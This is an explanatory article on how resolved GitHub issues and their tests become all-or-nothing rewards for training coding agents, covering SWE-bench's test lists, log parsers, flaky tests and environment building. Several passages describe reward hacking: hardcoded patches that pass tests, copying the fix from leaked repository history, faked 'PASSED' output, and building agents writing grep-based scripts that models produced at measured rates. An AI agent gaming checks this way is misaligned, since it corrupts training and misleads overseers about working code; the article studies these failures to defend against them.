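# Test-based rewards for repository-level software engineering: how real issues and their tests become a training signal

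## From a bug report to a reward: the basic idea

A coding agent is a large language model connected to a computer on which it can read files, edit them and run commands. Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and is trained on the scores it receives. This requires many programming tasks that a machine can grade, which developers can take from the public history of real software projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that a project's programmers have already resolved. The agent receives the code as it stood before their fix and tries to resolve the issue, then a script runs some of the project's tests on the result. The attempt earns a reward only if all of those tests pass. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents.

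### One small bug

An invented example will introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a small Python library converts written durations into minutes, with this function:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    hours, minutes = text.split("h")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes.rstrip("m"))
```

It returns 90 when given "1h30m". The library's files sit in a *repository*, which is the project's folder and a record of its changes. The record consists of *commits*, each a saved state of the whole project, so a programmer can go back to an earlier version. Many projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem or propose a change.

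One day a user calls the function with "2h" and the program crashes. Nothing follows the "h", and Python cannot turn an empty piece of text into a number. The user files an *issue*, a written report, under the title "parse_duration crashes when there are no minutes", and pastes in the line that triggers the crash. (People also file issues to ask for new features.)

Another programmer finds the cause and opens a *pull request*, or PR. This is a proposed set of changes that the maintainers, the people who look after the project, review and may merge into the code. The change to the function looks like this, with the old line marked by a minus and the new one by a plus:

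```diff
-    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes.rstrip("m"))
+    return int(hours) * 60 + int(minutes.rstrip("m") or 0)
```

A change written down in this format is a *patch*. The same pull request adds a *unit test*, a few lines of code that call one piece of the program with a known input and check the answer:

```python
def test_hours_only():
    assert parse_duration("2h") == 120
```

The library already had two tests. One checks that "1h30m" gives 90, and the other checks that a meaningless input such as "soon" raises an error. With the fix, all three tests pass, and the maintainers merge the pull request.

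Merging the pull request settles the issue for the project. The merged pull request can also be made into a training task, because it contains a written problem, one accepted solution and a way to check other solutions. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the issue as the problem statement, the code change as an expert's solution, and the tests as the *verifier*, meaning whatever turns a finished attempt into a reward.

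To make the conversion, researchers split the pull request into the *test patch*, which contains the changes to tests, and the *reference fix*, which contains everything else and which many papers call the gold patch. The agent starts from the *base commit*, the state of the repository just before the fix. The *environment* combines the base commit with the other software the project depends on and a command that runs the tests. Researchers usually store it as a Docker image, a package from which any suitable machine can start an identical copy of the system.

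### What the agent sees and what it must achieve

The agent gets the issue and the code at the base commit, but not the reference fix or the test patch. In the duration example, it could read the two old tests because they are already in the repository, but `test_hours_only` is added only at grading.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent basic tools for running shell commands, viewing and editing files, and submitting. With these, an agent might search the repository for `parse_duration`, call it with "2h" to see the crash, change the return line, write a quick test of its own and submit. A complete attempt is called a *rollout*, and in SWE-Master's training runs it can take up to 150 turns. The grading software then records the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to the original repository and runs the tests.

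Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, laid down which tests count. They sort them into two lists by running the tests once without and once with the reference fix:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Here that is `test_hours_only`.
- PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that pass both times. Here those are the two old tests.

The first list is there to show that the agent has dealt with the issue, and the second to show that it has not broken anything else along the way, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The reward is then:

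**R = 1 if every test in FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS passes on the patched code; otherwise R = 0.**

Song and colleagues train with this rule as their basic outcome reward. Xu and colleagues write the same thing as a product. If *o*ₜ is 1 when test *t* passes and 0 when it fails, and there are *m* tests in the two lists together, then

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t$$

and a single zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. Researchers call a task *resolved* when R = 1. Four possible submissions for the duration bug show how the rule behaves:

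| Submission | "2h" gives 120 | "1h30m" gives 90 | "soon" raises an error | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | fail | pass | pass | 0 |
| The reference fix | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Collect any digits in the text, count missing ones as zero | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Add a line that returns 120 when the text is exactly "2h" | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

The third submission fixes the reported crash, but it returns 0 for "soon", where the function used to raise an error. The PASS_TO_PASS tests are meant to catch this kind of regression. The fourth submission is useless as a fix because the function still crashes on "3h", but it receives the full reward.

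The rule gives no partial credit. In their analysis, Jimenez and colleagues distinguished several kinds of unsuccessful patch, including those that fix the issue but break older behaviour and those that pass only some of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. All of these count as failures, as does a patch that the software cannot apply to the code. The median SWE-bench task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so whether the agent solved the problem often depends on a single test.

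The arrangement works very well when the issue and that test match. In one SWE-bench task, the function `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue shows the crash, and the FAIL_TO_PASS test checks that the same input now gives the right expression. OpenAI had reviewers inspect SWE-bench tasks, and they gave both this issue and its test the best possible rating.

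### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its choices are partly random. Each attempt receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Song and colleagues, for example, run four attempts, or rollouts, on each task and compare the reward of each with the average of the other three. Suppose one of four attempts at the duration bug passes all three tests. Training then makes the steps in that attempt more likely, including any that had nothing to do with the success.

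Nobody has to show the model a correct patch. This is the main difference from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model to reproduce finished examples. A model trained on rewards can produce a fix entirely different from the one the maintainers merged, as long as it passes the tests. However, training judges success only by the tests, so the fourth row of the table would count as a success like any other.

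### From benchmark to training signal

The method began as a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for measuring what models can do. Jimenez and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, released this benchmark, SWE-bench, in October 2023. Earlier coding benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly posed self-contained problems with answers a few lines long. SWE-bench is "repository-level", which means that each task gives the model an entire project to work on. The researchers kept 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The reference fix adds or removes only about 33 lines on average, so a large part of the work is finding where to make the change.

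The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote each patch from files that a keyword search had picked out as possibly relevant, and it did not work as an agent or run any code. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the reference fix had changed, it resolved only 4.8%.

Those figures are now out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the newer model worked as an agent with a command line and the reviewers had removed many tasks that were close to impossible. *Contamination* makes the comparison even less reliable, since a model's training data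 may have included the tasks and their fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company examined could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI no longer publishes its scores on the benchmark.

The original SWE-bench project also had a training set of 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects. Unlike the benchmark's pull requests, these did not have to include tests, because Jimenez and colleagues were fine-tuning a model to reproduce the human patch. Developers only later used the benchmark's grading rule for training. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, a survey by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), traces this shift from static pairs of issue and fix to environments in which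 the model can run code and learn from the result. Chen and colleagues have since scaled this approach to 807,693 environments in many programming languages, using the pass or fail result of a test script directly as the reward.

A benchmark task and a training task can have the same parts but different uses. On a benchmark, the evaluator averages the zeros and ones into a percentage, the *resolved rate*, and a wrong verdict on one task changes it slightly. In training, each verdict contributes to a change in the model. Developers also have to keep the two sets of tasks separate, because they can't use a benchmark to measure how well a model solves new tasks if the model has trained on that benchmark. For this reason, Chen and colleagues removed every pull request that overlapped with known benchmarks.

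The known weaknesses of SWE-bench tasks are also relevant to training, because training tasks are built in much the same way and are likely to have more flaws. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and better tested, whereas a collection of 807,693 tasks has to draw on more than 52,000 repositories of every sort. Chen and colleagues themselves report ambiguous problem statements and tests that do not match them.

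### When the reward is wrong

The mismatch arises because nothing in the construction of open datasets guarantees that a training task's three components, the issue, the tests and the reference fix, agree, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE*. Whoever wrote the issue usually did so before a fix existed. Whoever wrote the test already had the fix and wanted to make sure that the bug stayed fixed, which is much easier than rejecting every wrong patch a model might produce.

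A *false negative* is a correct patch that gets no reward. If the merged pull request had moved the arithmetic into a new helper function, `split_units`, and the new test had called it, an agent with a correct one-line fix would score zero because it couldn't have guessed the function's name from the issue.

A *false positive* is a wrong or illegitimate patch that gets the reward, like the line that returns 120 for "2h" and nothing else.

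*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. The Qwen Team builds Alibaba's models, and several of its members also worked on SWE-Universe, so the warning comes from people who use such rewards at scale.

*Leakage* is a separate problem, in which the agent can find the answer while it works. For instance, the agent's copy of the duration library might still contain the later commit with the merged fix, which one command would display. The Qwen Team treats exploiting such a leak as a special case of a false positive, but it needs a different remedy. Better tests would not expose an agent that copies the maintainers' fix, because the patch really does repair the function. The fault lies in how the agent got the patch, which a verifier that checks only the final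 code cannot detect.

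## Choosing which tests must flip and which must keep passing

Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests for SWE-bench with a script that compared two runs, one without the reference fix and one with it. Later datasets, including those made for training, use variations of this procedure.

### From pull requests to candidate tasks

The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that met three conditions. The maintainers had merged the pull request. Its title, description or commit messages referred to an issue, with a phrase such as "fixes #24". It also changed at least one file with a word like "test" or "testing" in its path, which suggests that the programmer wrote tests for the change. About 12% of them, or 11,407, met all three conditions.

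The script also uses file paths to separate the test patch from the reference fix, putting any change to a file with a testing word in its path into the test patch. This rule requires no understanding of the code, but it fails when tests are in the same file as the code they check, as they often are in languages such as Rust. Those tests end up in the reference fix, so a grader that adds only the test patch never runs them. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) used a similar path rule in *SWE-rebench V2* to build 32,079 training tasks in 20 languages, and they flag tasks whose reference fix contains test code.

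### Two runs and four lists

For each candidate, the SWE-bench script restores the base commit, installs the project and applies the test patch. It runs every test in the files that the test patch changed and saves the output as a log. Then it applies the reference fix, runs the same tests again and saves a second log. A small program, the *parser*, turns each log into a table of test names and results.

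Comparing the tables sorts the tests into four lists. FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS make up the reward. FAIL_TO_FAIL holds tests that fail both times, for instance because the environment lacks something they need. PASS_TO_FAIL holds tests that pass before the maintainers' reference fix is applied and fail afterward. Jimenez and colleagues save the last two lists but ignore them when grading, because the reference fix would not pass those tests.

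A candidate becomes a task only if every step works and at least one test goes from fail to pass. Of the 11,407 candidates, 2,294 qualified, or one in five. Roughly half dropped out because the project failed to install or run. The yield differed a lot between projects. Django, a web framework, supplied 850 tasks, or 37% of the benchmark, from 16,914 pull requests, while the plotting library Matplotlib supplied 184 from almost as many.

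An invented example shows all four lists at work. Suppose the duration library also has a function that turns minutes back into text:

```python
def format_duration(minutes):
    hours, rest = divmod(minutes, 60)
    return f"{hours}h{rest}m"
```

A user complains that 120 minutes is formatted as "2h0m" and asks for "2h". The maintainers merge a fix that leaves out the minutes when there are none, and they add a test to a file that already has five. One of the old tests needs a German language pack that the environment does not have. The maintainers forgot to update another, which checks that the text for 180 minutes is four characters long. The fix changes that text from "3h0m" to "3h", so the test now fails.

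Three agents now submit patches:

- Patch A builds the text in two steps and adds the minutes only if there are any. The code differs from the reference fix but gives the same results.
- Patch B deletes "0m" wherever it occurs in the output. This turns "2h0m" into "2h", but it also turns "1h30m" into "1h3".
- Patch C rewords a comment and changes nothing else.

| Test | Before fix | After fix | List | A | B | C |
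|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 gives "2h" (new) | fail | pass | FAIL_TO_PASS | pass | pass | fail |
| 90 gives "1h30m" | pass | pass | PASS_TO_PASS | pass | fail | pass |
| 45 gives "0h45m" | pass | pass | PASS_TO_PASS | pass | pass | pass |
| 75 survives conversion to text and back | pass | pass | PASS_TO_PASS | pass | pass | pass |
| 180 gives four characters | pass | fail | PASS_TO_FAIL | fail | fail | pass |
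| German output | fail | fail | FAIL_TO_FAIL | fail | fail | fail |
| **Reward** | | | | **1** | **0** | **0** |

Patches A and C each pass four of the six tests, so counting passes would not distinguish the correct patch from the one that does nothing. The lists distinguish them because only the tests in the first four rows affect the reward. Patch B fails because of a single PASS_TO_PASS test. If the file had no test for 90 minutes or another time ending in zero, Patch B would have earned the full reward.

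A task's protection against this sort of breakage therefore depends on how many tests the project keeps in the edited files. The average number of PASS_TO_PASS tests is about 33 for Flask, a small web framework, but 242 for Matplotlib. The number of FAIL_TO_PASS tests varies even more. The median is one, but the average is 9.1 because a few tasks have hundreds and one has 1,633.

### Tests outside the edited files, and tests that go missing

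SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request edited. Suppose the duration library also prints a weekly report, which is tested in a separate file. A patch that fixes "2h0m" but breaks the report would still receive the reward. Old tests unrelated to the issue still count if they are in the same file as the new one.

Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's whole test suite before and after the fix to detect side effects elsewhere in the code. This takes more computing time, and each additional test can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark in the same style, human reviewers removed irrelevant tests from each FAIL_TO_PASS list and dropped the problem if no suitable test remained.

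A listed test can also be missing from the log at grading. Jimenez and colleagues count it as failed. Without this rule, a patch that crashed the test program at startup would record no failures and might pass. But the rule also means that a fault in the test environment is scored the same way as a bad patch. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation for the benchmark's grading code, the grader now flags signs of a broken environment, such as a machine that has run out of memory. The flag is only advisory, and the task still counts as unresolved.

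A skipped test counts against the patch if it is FAIL_TO_PASS but not if it is PASS_TO_PASS. According to a comment in the code, skipped FAIL_TO_PASS tests count because an earlier version of the logic would have given full marks to a patch that made all of them skip. For six JavaScript projects, the grader counts only explicit failures, so a missing test passes. The grader therefore also needs evidence that the tests started. Otherwise, a patch would have earned the reward when the browser failed to launch.

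### Reading the results

All of this assumes that the parser reads the log correctly. Test programs print their results for people to read, in formats that vary by project. SWE-bench uses handwritten parsers that search the text for patterns. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these parsers average 23 lines.

Yu and colleagues found that these parsers often misread the log. In one Django task, a test passed both before and after the fix, but the log put the test's name on one line and its description, followed by "ok", on the next. The parser took the text before "ok" as the name, so PASS_TO_PASS listed a test called "Regression for #9362". In another Django task, the parser made the same mistake on 55 PASS_TO_PASS tests, naming one of them "Tests altering of the primary key."

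With a corrected parser, the lists changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of smaller, more self-contained tasks, and for 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Django and SymPy accounted for 247 of the 271. Yu and colleagues then graded patches from the public leaderboards again. They found 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the original parser had let through. (They found others by writing additional tests, which is a separate problem.)

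The damage is probably smaller than the number of affected tasks suggests. The same parser reads the log at grading, so it usually gets a test's name wrong in the same way and the name still matches the list. The errors matter when, for example, two tests share a description and one result overwrites the other. The human reviewers who checked SWE-bench Verified were judging issues and tests, which makes this kind of error easy to overlook. The current Django parser still contains the comment "This is very brittle, we should do better".

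Handwritten parsers also do not scale to thousands of projects. Badertdinov and colleagues give a language model sample logs from each project and have it write the parser. If that parser fails on other logs from the project, they generate a new one, up to five times. Where they can, they have the test program write a structured XML report instead of parsing its printed output, which can vary between runs. In Scala projects, for example, the order and even the names of the printed tests can change.

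*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses exit codes instead of parsers. When a program finishes, it returns a number called the *exit code* to the operating system. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. Most test programs follow this convention, so a grader can print the exit code at the end of the log and read it there. To check the method, Guo and colleagues ran the tests in 1,059 environments before and after the reference fix. They excluded 33 runs that had not built properly or had returned no exit code, and inspected the other 2,085 logs by hand. The exit code matched the human verdict in all of them.

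An exit code shows whether a test run succeeded as a whole, but not which tests passed. In the duration example, the test for German output fails even with the reference fix, so the exit code signals failure with and without the fix, and a pipeline that grades by exit code would discard a good task. Such a pipeline has to choose a test command that runs only tests that pass with the reference fix.

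SWE-bench now combines the two methods. Its grader reads individual test results from the log and rejects the run if the exit code signals failure but the log shows no failed test. This check is meant to catch patches that make the program print its own "PASSED" lines.

### Tests that cannot run before the fix

An exit code also doesn't show whether a test failed or never started. Guo and colleagues used exit codes to find tasks that go from fail to pass, and this automatic check labelled 778 of 1,030 environments as valid. It missed none of the valid ones, but people who read the logs rejected 60 of the 778. In all 60, the tests could not run until the reference fix was in place. Guo and colleagues call this *error2pass*.

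One case comes from attrs, a Python library. The reference fix adds a function named `to_bool`, and the new version of the test file begins by importing it. Before the fix, the function doesn't exist, so Python raises an error while loading the file and no tests run. After the fix, all 21 tests in the file pass. An agent that solved the problem but named its function `to_boolean` would fail all 21, including tests of functions it had not changed.

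Such a task also loses most of its ability to detect breakage. If the pipeline treats tests that did not run as failures, all 21 tests go into FAIL_TO_PASS, even those that check old behaviour, and PASS_TO_PASS is empty. The final reward is the same, because the agent has to pass the tests in both lists. But anyone who uses the lists to judge what a patch got right or wrong, or to give partial credit, will get misleading results.

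Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated the problem. Their procedure searches the log from before the fix for two Python errors: `ImportError`, which appears when code imports something that does not exist, and `AttributeError`, which appears when code uses a property or function that an object lacks. Either can mean that a test relies on a name the programmer made up while writing the fix, like `split_units` in the duration library, so the procedure is meant to remove every task whose log contains one of these errors. It missed at least one such task in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI later found tests that import a function the issue never mentions.

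The filter also removes fair tasks. Many ordinary bugs show up as an `AttributeError`, for example when a function returns nothing and the next line tries to use the result. A correct test for such a bug produces the error that disqualifies the task. So does a correct test for a feature request that includes the new function's exact name. Filtering on the log text takes little work, but it skews the collection away from new features and towards certain kinds of bugs.

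Java programs must be compiled before they run, so a test that mentions an undefined function stops the build. Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, count such a build error as a failed test, which is the opposite of the intended rule in SWE-bench for Python. They want to evaluate tests that a model writes from an issue, so they took 291 distinct Java tasks from two published benchmarks and reran the developers' tests. Some tests passed even without the fix, and others did not go from fail to pass. Only 250 tasks were left, although both benchmarks had already selected their tasks by running them.

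### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test gives different results on the same code. It might depend on timing, on the order in which tests run, or on a website that is sometimes down. Programmers usually run a flaky test again and move on, but if a grader runs the tests once and requires every one to pass, a single flaky failure can make a correct patch fail.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If each of *n* tests fails by chance with probability *p*, independently of the others, the grader rejects a correct patch with probability

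$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a task has the median of 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999⁵¹, or about 5%, so about one correct patch in 20 gets no reward. With a full suite of 5,000 such tests, over 99% of correct patches would get no reward. Real flakiness is less evenly spread, since most tests never fail by chance and a few do so often, but pipelines that run whole suites still need to find those few.

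Flaky tests can also corrupt the lists. If a flaky test happens to fail in the run before the fix and pass in the run after it, the script puts it in FAIL_TO_PASS even though it has nothing to do with the issue. If it is the only test in that list, an agent can make no changes and still receive the reward most of the time.

The usual defence is repetition. Badertdinov and colleagues run every candidate three times and keep it only if all test results stay the same. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), another automated pipeline, does this with the reference fix, using a fresh container for each of the three runs. Three runs are few by the standards of research on flaky tests. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) uses 500, and *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) uses 10,000. The chance of seeing both a pass and a failure depends on how often the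 test fails:

| The test fails by chance | 3 runs | 500 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 100 | 3% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.3% | 39% | over 99.9% |

Three runs will catch most tests that fail about half the time but miss nearly all of those that fail only rarely. That is reasonable for a single test, because one that fails once in 1,000 runs does little harm, but it is less acceptable for a task with hundreds of such tests.

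How a pipeline repeats test runs also affects which unreliable tests it admits. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training pipeline that retries failed runs of the reference fix up to ten times. If a pipeline accepts the task as soon as one of ten attempts passes, it will almost certainly admit a test that fails half the time. Requiring three identical results would remove that test three times out of four.

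More runs do not expose a flaky test if the conditions that make it fail are absent. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) revisited 137 tests that earlier research had labelled flaky, aiming for 100 runs of each. It used both plain repetition and Shaker, a tool that puts the machine under stress. Only 45.3% of the tests were flaky again under either technique. One plausible reason is that the researchers ran each test alone, so a test that fails because of something another test left behind could not fail. A training pipeline could instead miss flaky tests by checking its tasks on a lightly loaded machine and then training on a heavily loaded one.

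The best direct measurement on SWE-bench tasks found that test results rarely changed between runs. Ding and colleagues took 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses SWE-bench Verified scores to compare versions of itself. They ran the tests on each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. With four processors, only two evaluations gave mixed results, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Reducing the computing power changed the majority result for those two evaluations and no others. However, people had reviewed these tasks, and the sample covers at most 200 of them, so tests in a large, automatically built collection could well be less reliable.

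Lasting changes in the evaluation setup caused more disagreement than chance did. In 23 of the 1,929 evaluations, all six new runs contradicted the original verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, and the researchers had cut off internet access. Seven followed a revision of the official test list that removed a test the original run had not reported as passing. The last seven, all on one Django task, had no identifiable cause and did not recur on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues repeated the evaluations with newly built environment images, 16 majority verdicts changed, although the patches were the same.

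## Building environments in which the tests run

The same test on the same code can give a different result when researchers rebuild the environment, because the result also depends on all the surrounding software. To test a fix from 2015, researchers have to recreate an environment in which the project worked at the time, and a large training set requires this for thousands of projects.

### Why old code stops running

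Suppose the duration library needs a made-up package called `timewords`. The library's list of *dependencies*, the packages it needs, contains the line `timewords >= 2.0`. This dependency is *unpinned* because the line sets a minimum version rather than an exact one. When the maintainers fixed the "2h" crash, the newest version was 2.3. An installer run today fetches version 5.1, which no longer has a function the library calls. All three tests now fail with or without the fix, even though nobody has changed the repository.

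The environments for SWE-bench's Django tasks contain lines of this kind, such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2`. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark regularly, points out that two builds from the same instructions can therefore differ, and that a build fails if a package has moved or disappeared. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark that goes beyond bug fixes in a single repository, mentions that builds also often fail because many projects need compilers and system libraries that their dependency files leave out.

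Old code may also need an old version of its programming language, which comes with old tools. One Django task from 2015 uses Python 3.5 and version 10 of pip, Python's package installer. An engineer at Epoch AI wanted to stop pip from keeping copies of its downloads, so he set the option `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1, as the current documentation instructs. Some images then failed to build, because versions of pip before 19 crash on that value. He spent a day on the problem. Setting the option to 0 worked everywhere, even though that looks like the opposite instruction.

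Projects in languages such as C and C++ need a further step, because the computer runs a compiled program and not the source code. If the environment doesn't recompile the project after applying a patch, the tests run the old program and even the reference fix fails. In SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues have the test procedure rebuild such projects after each patch.

### From hand-made environments to stored images

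Jimenez and colleagues built the first SWE-bench environments by hand, one for each release version of a project. A separate environment for each task would have been the most reliable choice but far too much work, and a single environment for each project would not have suited its older versions. For each release, they took the latest task, read the project's installation guides, and worked out the Python version, the dependencies and the installation command. Every other task from that release had to run in the same environment. About half the candidates dropped out at this stage.

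The SWE-bench team created these environments with conda, a tool that keeps each project's Python version and packages separate from those of other projects. A conda environment still relies on the operating system of the computer it runs on. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that even after an April 2024 update specified package versions, results varied with the platform and the user's own settings. In June 2024 the team moved the whole evaluation to Docker, whose images also include the operating system's files.

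Docker does not solve the problem of unpinned dependencies by itself. A *Dockerfile* is a list of instructions for building an image, and rebuilding the image downloads the packages again, possibly in different versions. A finished image stays the same, so Epoch AI published ready-made images for 2,290 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. It could not build the other four.

Storing an image for every task takes a lot of space, but much of the content is the same across images. Docker builds images in layers and stores a layer only once if several images share it. In one Django image, the task's own layer took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's history (which can also leak the fix). Epoch AI moved the download of the repository into a layer that many Django tasks share, which cut the task's own layer to 40 MB. This and similar changes shrank the whole collection from 684 to 67 GiB. One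 machine could then run the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in little more than an hour. Such savings matter even more in training, where the agent attempts each task several times.

### Models that do the installing

SWE-bench was limited to 12 projects because its environments were made by hand. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) also groups tasks by release but uses a language model to work out the installation. The model picks out files likely to contain instructions and turns them into an installation recipe. If the installation or the tests fail, it reads the error log and revises the recipe. The model wrote up to three recipes per task, and in 31% of repositories at least one task had a working recipe. After each success, the pipeline records the exact version of every package so that others can recreate the environment.

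In this arrangement the model follows a fixed sequence of steps. An interactive *building agent* can instead try a command, see what goes wrong and decide what to do next, as a programmer would. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 103 tasks, each from a different repository, for which people had already written working instructions. An attempt succeeded only if it produced exactly the same FAIL_TO_PASS tests as the human setup. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success:

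| Setup method | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, large model | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Interactive agent, small model | 17.4% | 30.5% | 46.1% |
| Interactive agent, large model | 27.1% | 44.4% | 62.7% |

A 30-billion-parameter model working interactively did better than a 480-billion-parameter model following fixed steps. Retries helped the interactive agents much more, probably because their attempts can take quite different routes, while the fixed sequence tends to repeat its mistakes.

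In production, however, Badertdinov and colleagues allowed the agent only one attempt per repository to save money. The agent worked on the most recent task, and the pipeline reused that setup for all the repository's other tasks. Setup succeeded for only about 20% of repositories. Common failures included the wrong version of a compiler or language, missing system libraries, and packages that only the project's own developers can download. Sometimes the agent stopped too early, leaving a setup that looked right but was incomplete.

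Guo and colleagues divide the work in SWE-Factory among four agents. The first collects information from the repository, the second writes the Dockerfile, and the third writes the test script. The fourth runs the tests with the reference fix in place, reads the log if anything fails, and sends instructions back to whichever agent made the mistake. The system keeps every setup that worked and offers the one from the nearest version as a starting point for the next task.

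With GPT-4.1-mini, this system declared success on 384 of 671 issues (57.2%), but people who checked the results accepted only 269 (40.1%). Most of the difference arises because the fourth agent only checks that the tests pass with the fix, not that they fail without it, so a script that passes in both cases counts as a success. Of the 381 environments that Guo and colleagues could evaluate further, 93 had tests that did not go from failing to passing. The researchers rejected another 19 because the tests could not run at all before the fix.

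### A script that must fail once and pass once

For SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues let the building agent check the repository both with and without the fix as it works. A language model first splits a pull request into a test patch and a fix, whereas SWE-bench separates them by file name. They then apply the test patch to the repository and give the agent three tools. One is a command line for installing software and writing files. The other two, `switch-to-resolved` and `switch-to-bug`, apply and remove the fix, and the agent can use them at any time.

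The agent must write a script called `evaluation.sh`, whose exit code indicates whether the code passes, as in SWE-Factory. The pipeline runs each submitted script on both versions of the code and accepts it only if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Otherwise the agent learns that the check failed and tries again, within a limit such as 100 turns. Retrying raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

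A script can meet this condition without testing anything. Here are three possible scripts for the duration bug, each a single line:

```bash
# A: run the project's own tests
python -m pytest tests/test_durations.py

# B: run a new test written by the agent
python -c 'from durations import parse_duration; assert parse_duration("2h") == 120'

# C: search the source text for part of the fix
grep -q "or 0" durations.py
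```

All three scripts fail before the reference fix and pass after it, but Script C only searches the file for the characters `or 0`, which appear in the maintainers' fix. An equally good fix that used `or "0"` would fail the check, and adding the comment `# or 0` without fixing the bug would pass it.

Chen and colleagues accept the first two types and call the third a hack. In one of their examples, the agent "tested" a fix to a Scala project by searching the source for certain code structures. To catch such scripts, a language model reads each one and looks for commands that inspect the source text instead of running a build or test. If this *hacking detector* finds any, the attempt counts as a failure and the agent has to write another script. The check runs while the agent is still working, so the pipeline doesn't have to discard a task because of a bad script.

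Chen and colleagues ran nine models on 320 pull requests, 40 from each of eight language groups, to see how often the models take this shortcut. The "fails, then passes" column counts every script that distinguishes the two states, and the next column counts only those that the detector did not flag. The C/C++ figures also exclude hacks.

| Model | Fails, then passes | Also passes the detector | Gap in points | C/C++ only |
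|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.1 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 7.2 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 10.0 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 69.7% | 2.8 | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 66.9% | 4.7 | 30.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 58.4% | 5.6 | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9% | 54.7% | 7.2 | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.4% | 54.1% | 5.3 | 15.0% |
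| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 48.8% | 6.9 | 35.0% |

Without the detector, Claude Sonnet 4 would have come first, although more than one in ten of its apparently successful scripts was a hack. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-Next-80A3 for this job on records of successful builds without hacks. It beat Claude Opus 4.5 by two pull requests out of 320, which is well within chance, so its real advantage is that it is cheaper and faster to run. The small gap between its two scores needs some caution, because it may partly have learned to write scripts that the detector accepts. The same model serves as builder and detector in the pipeline, and its training examples excluded scripts marked as hacks.

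C and C++ were the hardest languages for seven of the nine models, and C# was the hardest for the other two. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, and their working scripts average 46 lines, compared with 19 for Rust, where most projects use the same build tool. The difference also affects the makeup of the dataset. Only 37,228 of the final environments, fewer than 5%, are for C or C++, while Python, JavaScript and TypeScript together make up nearly half.

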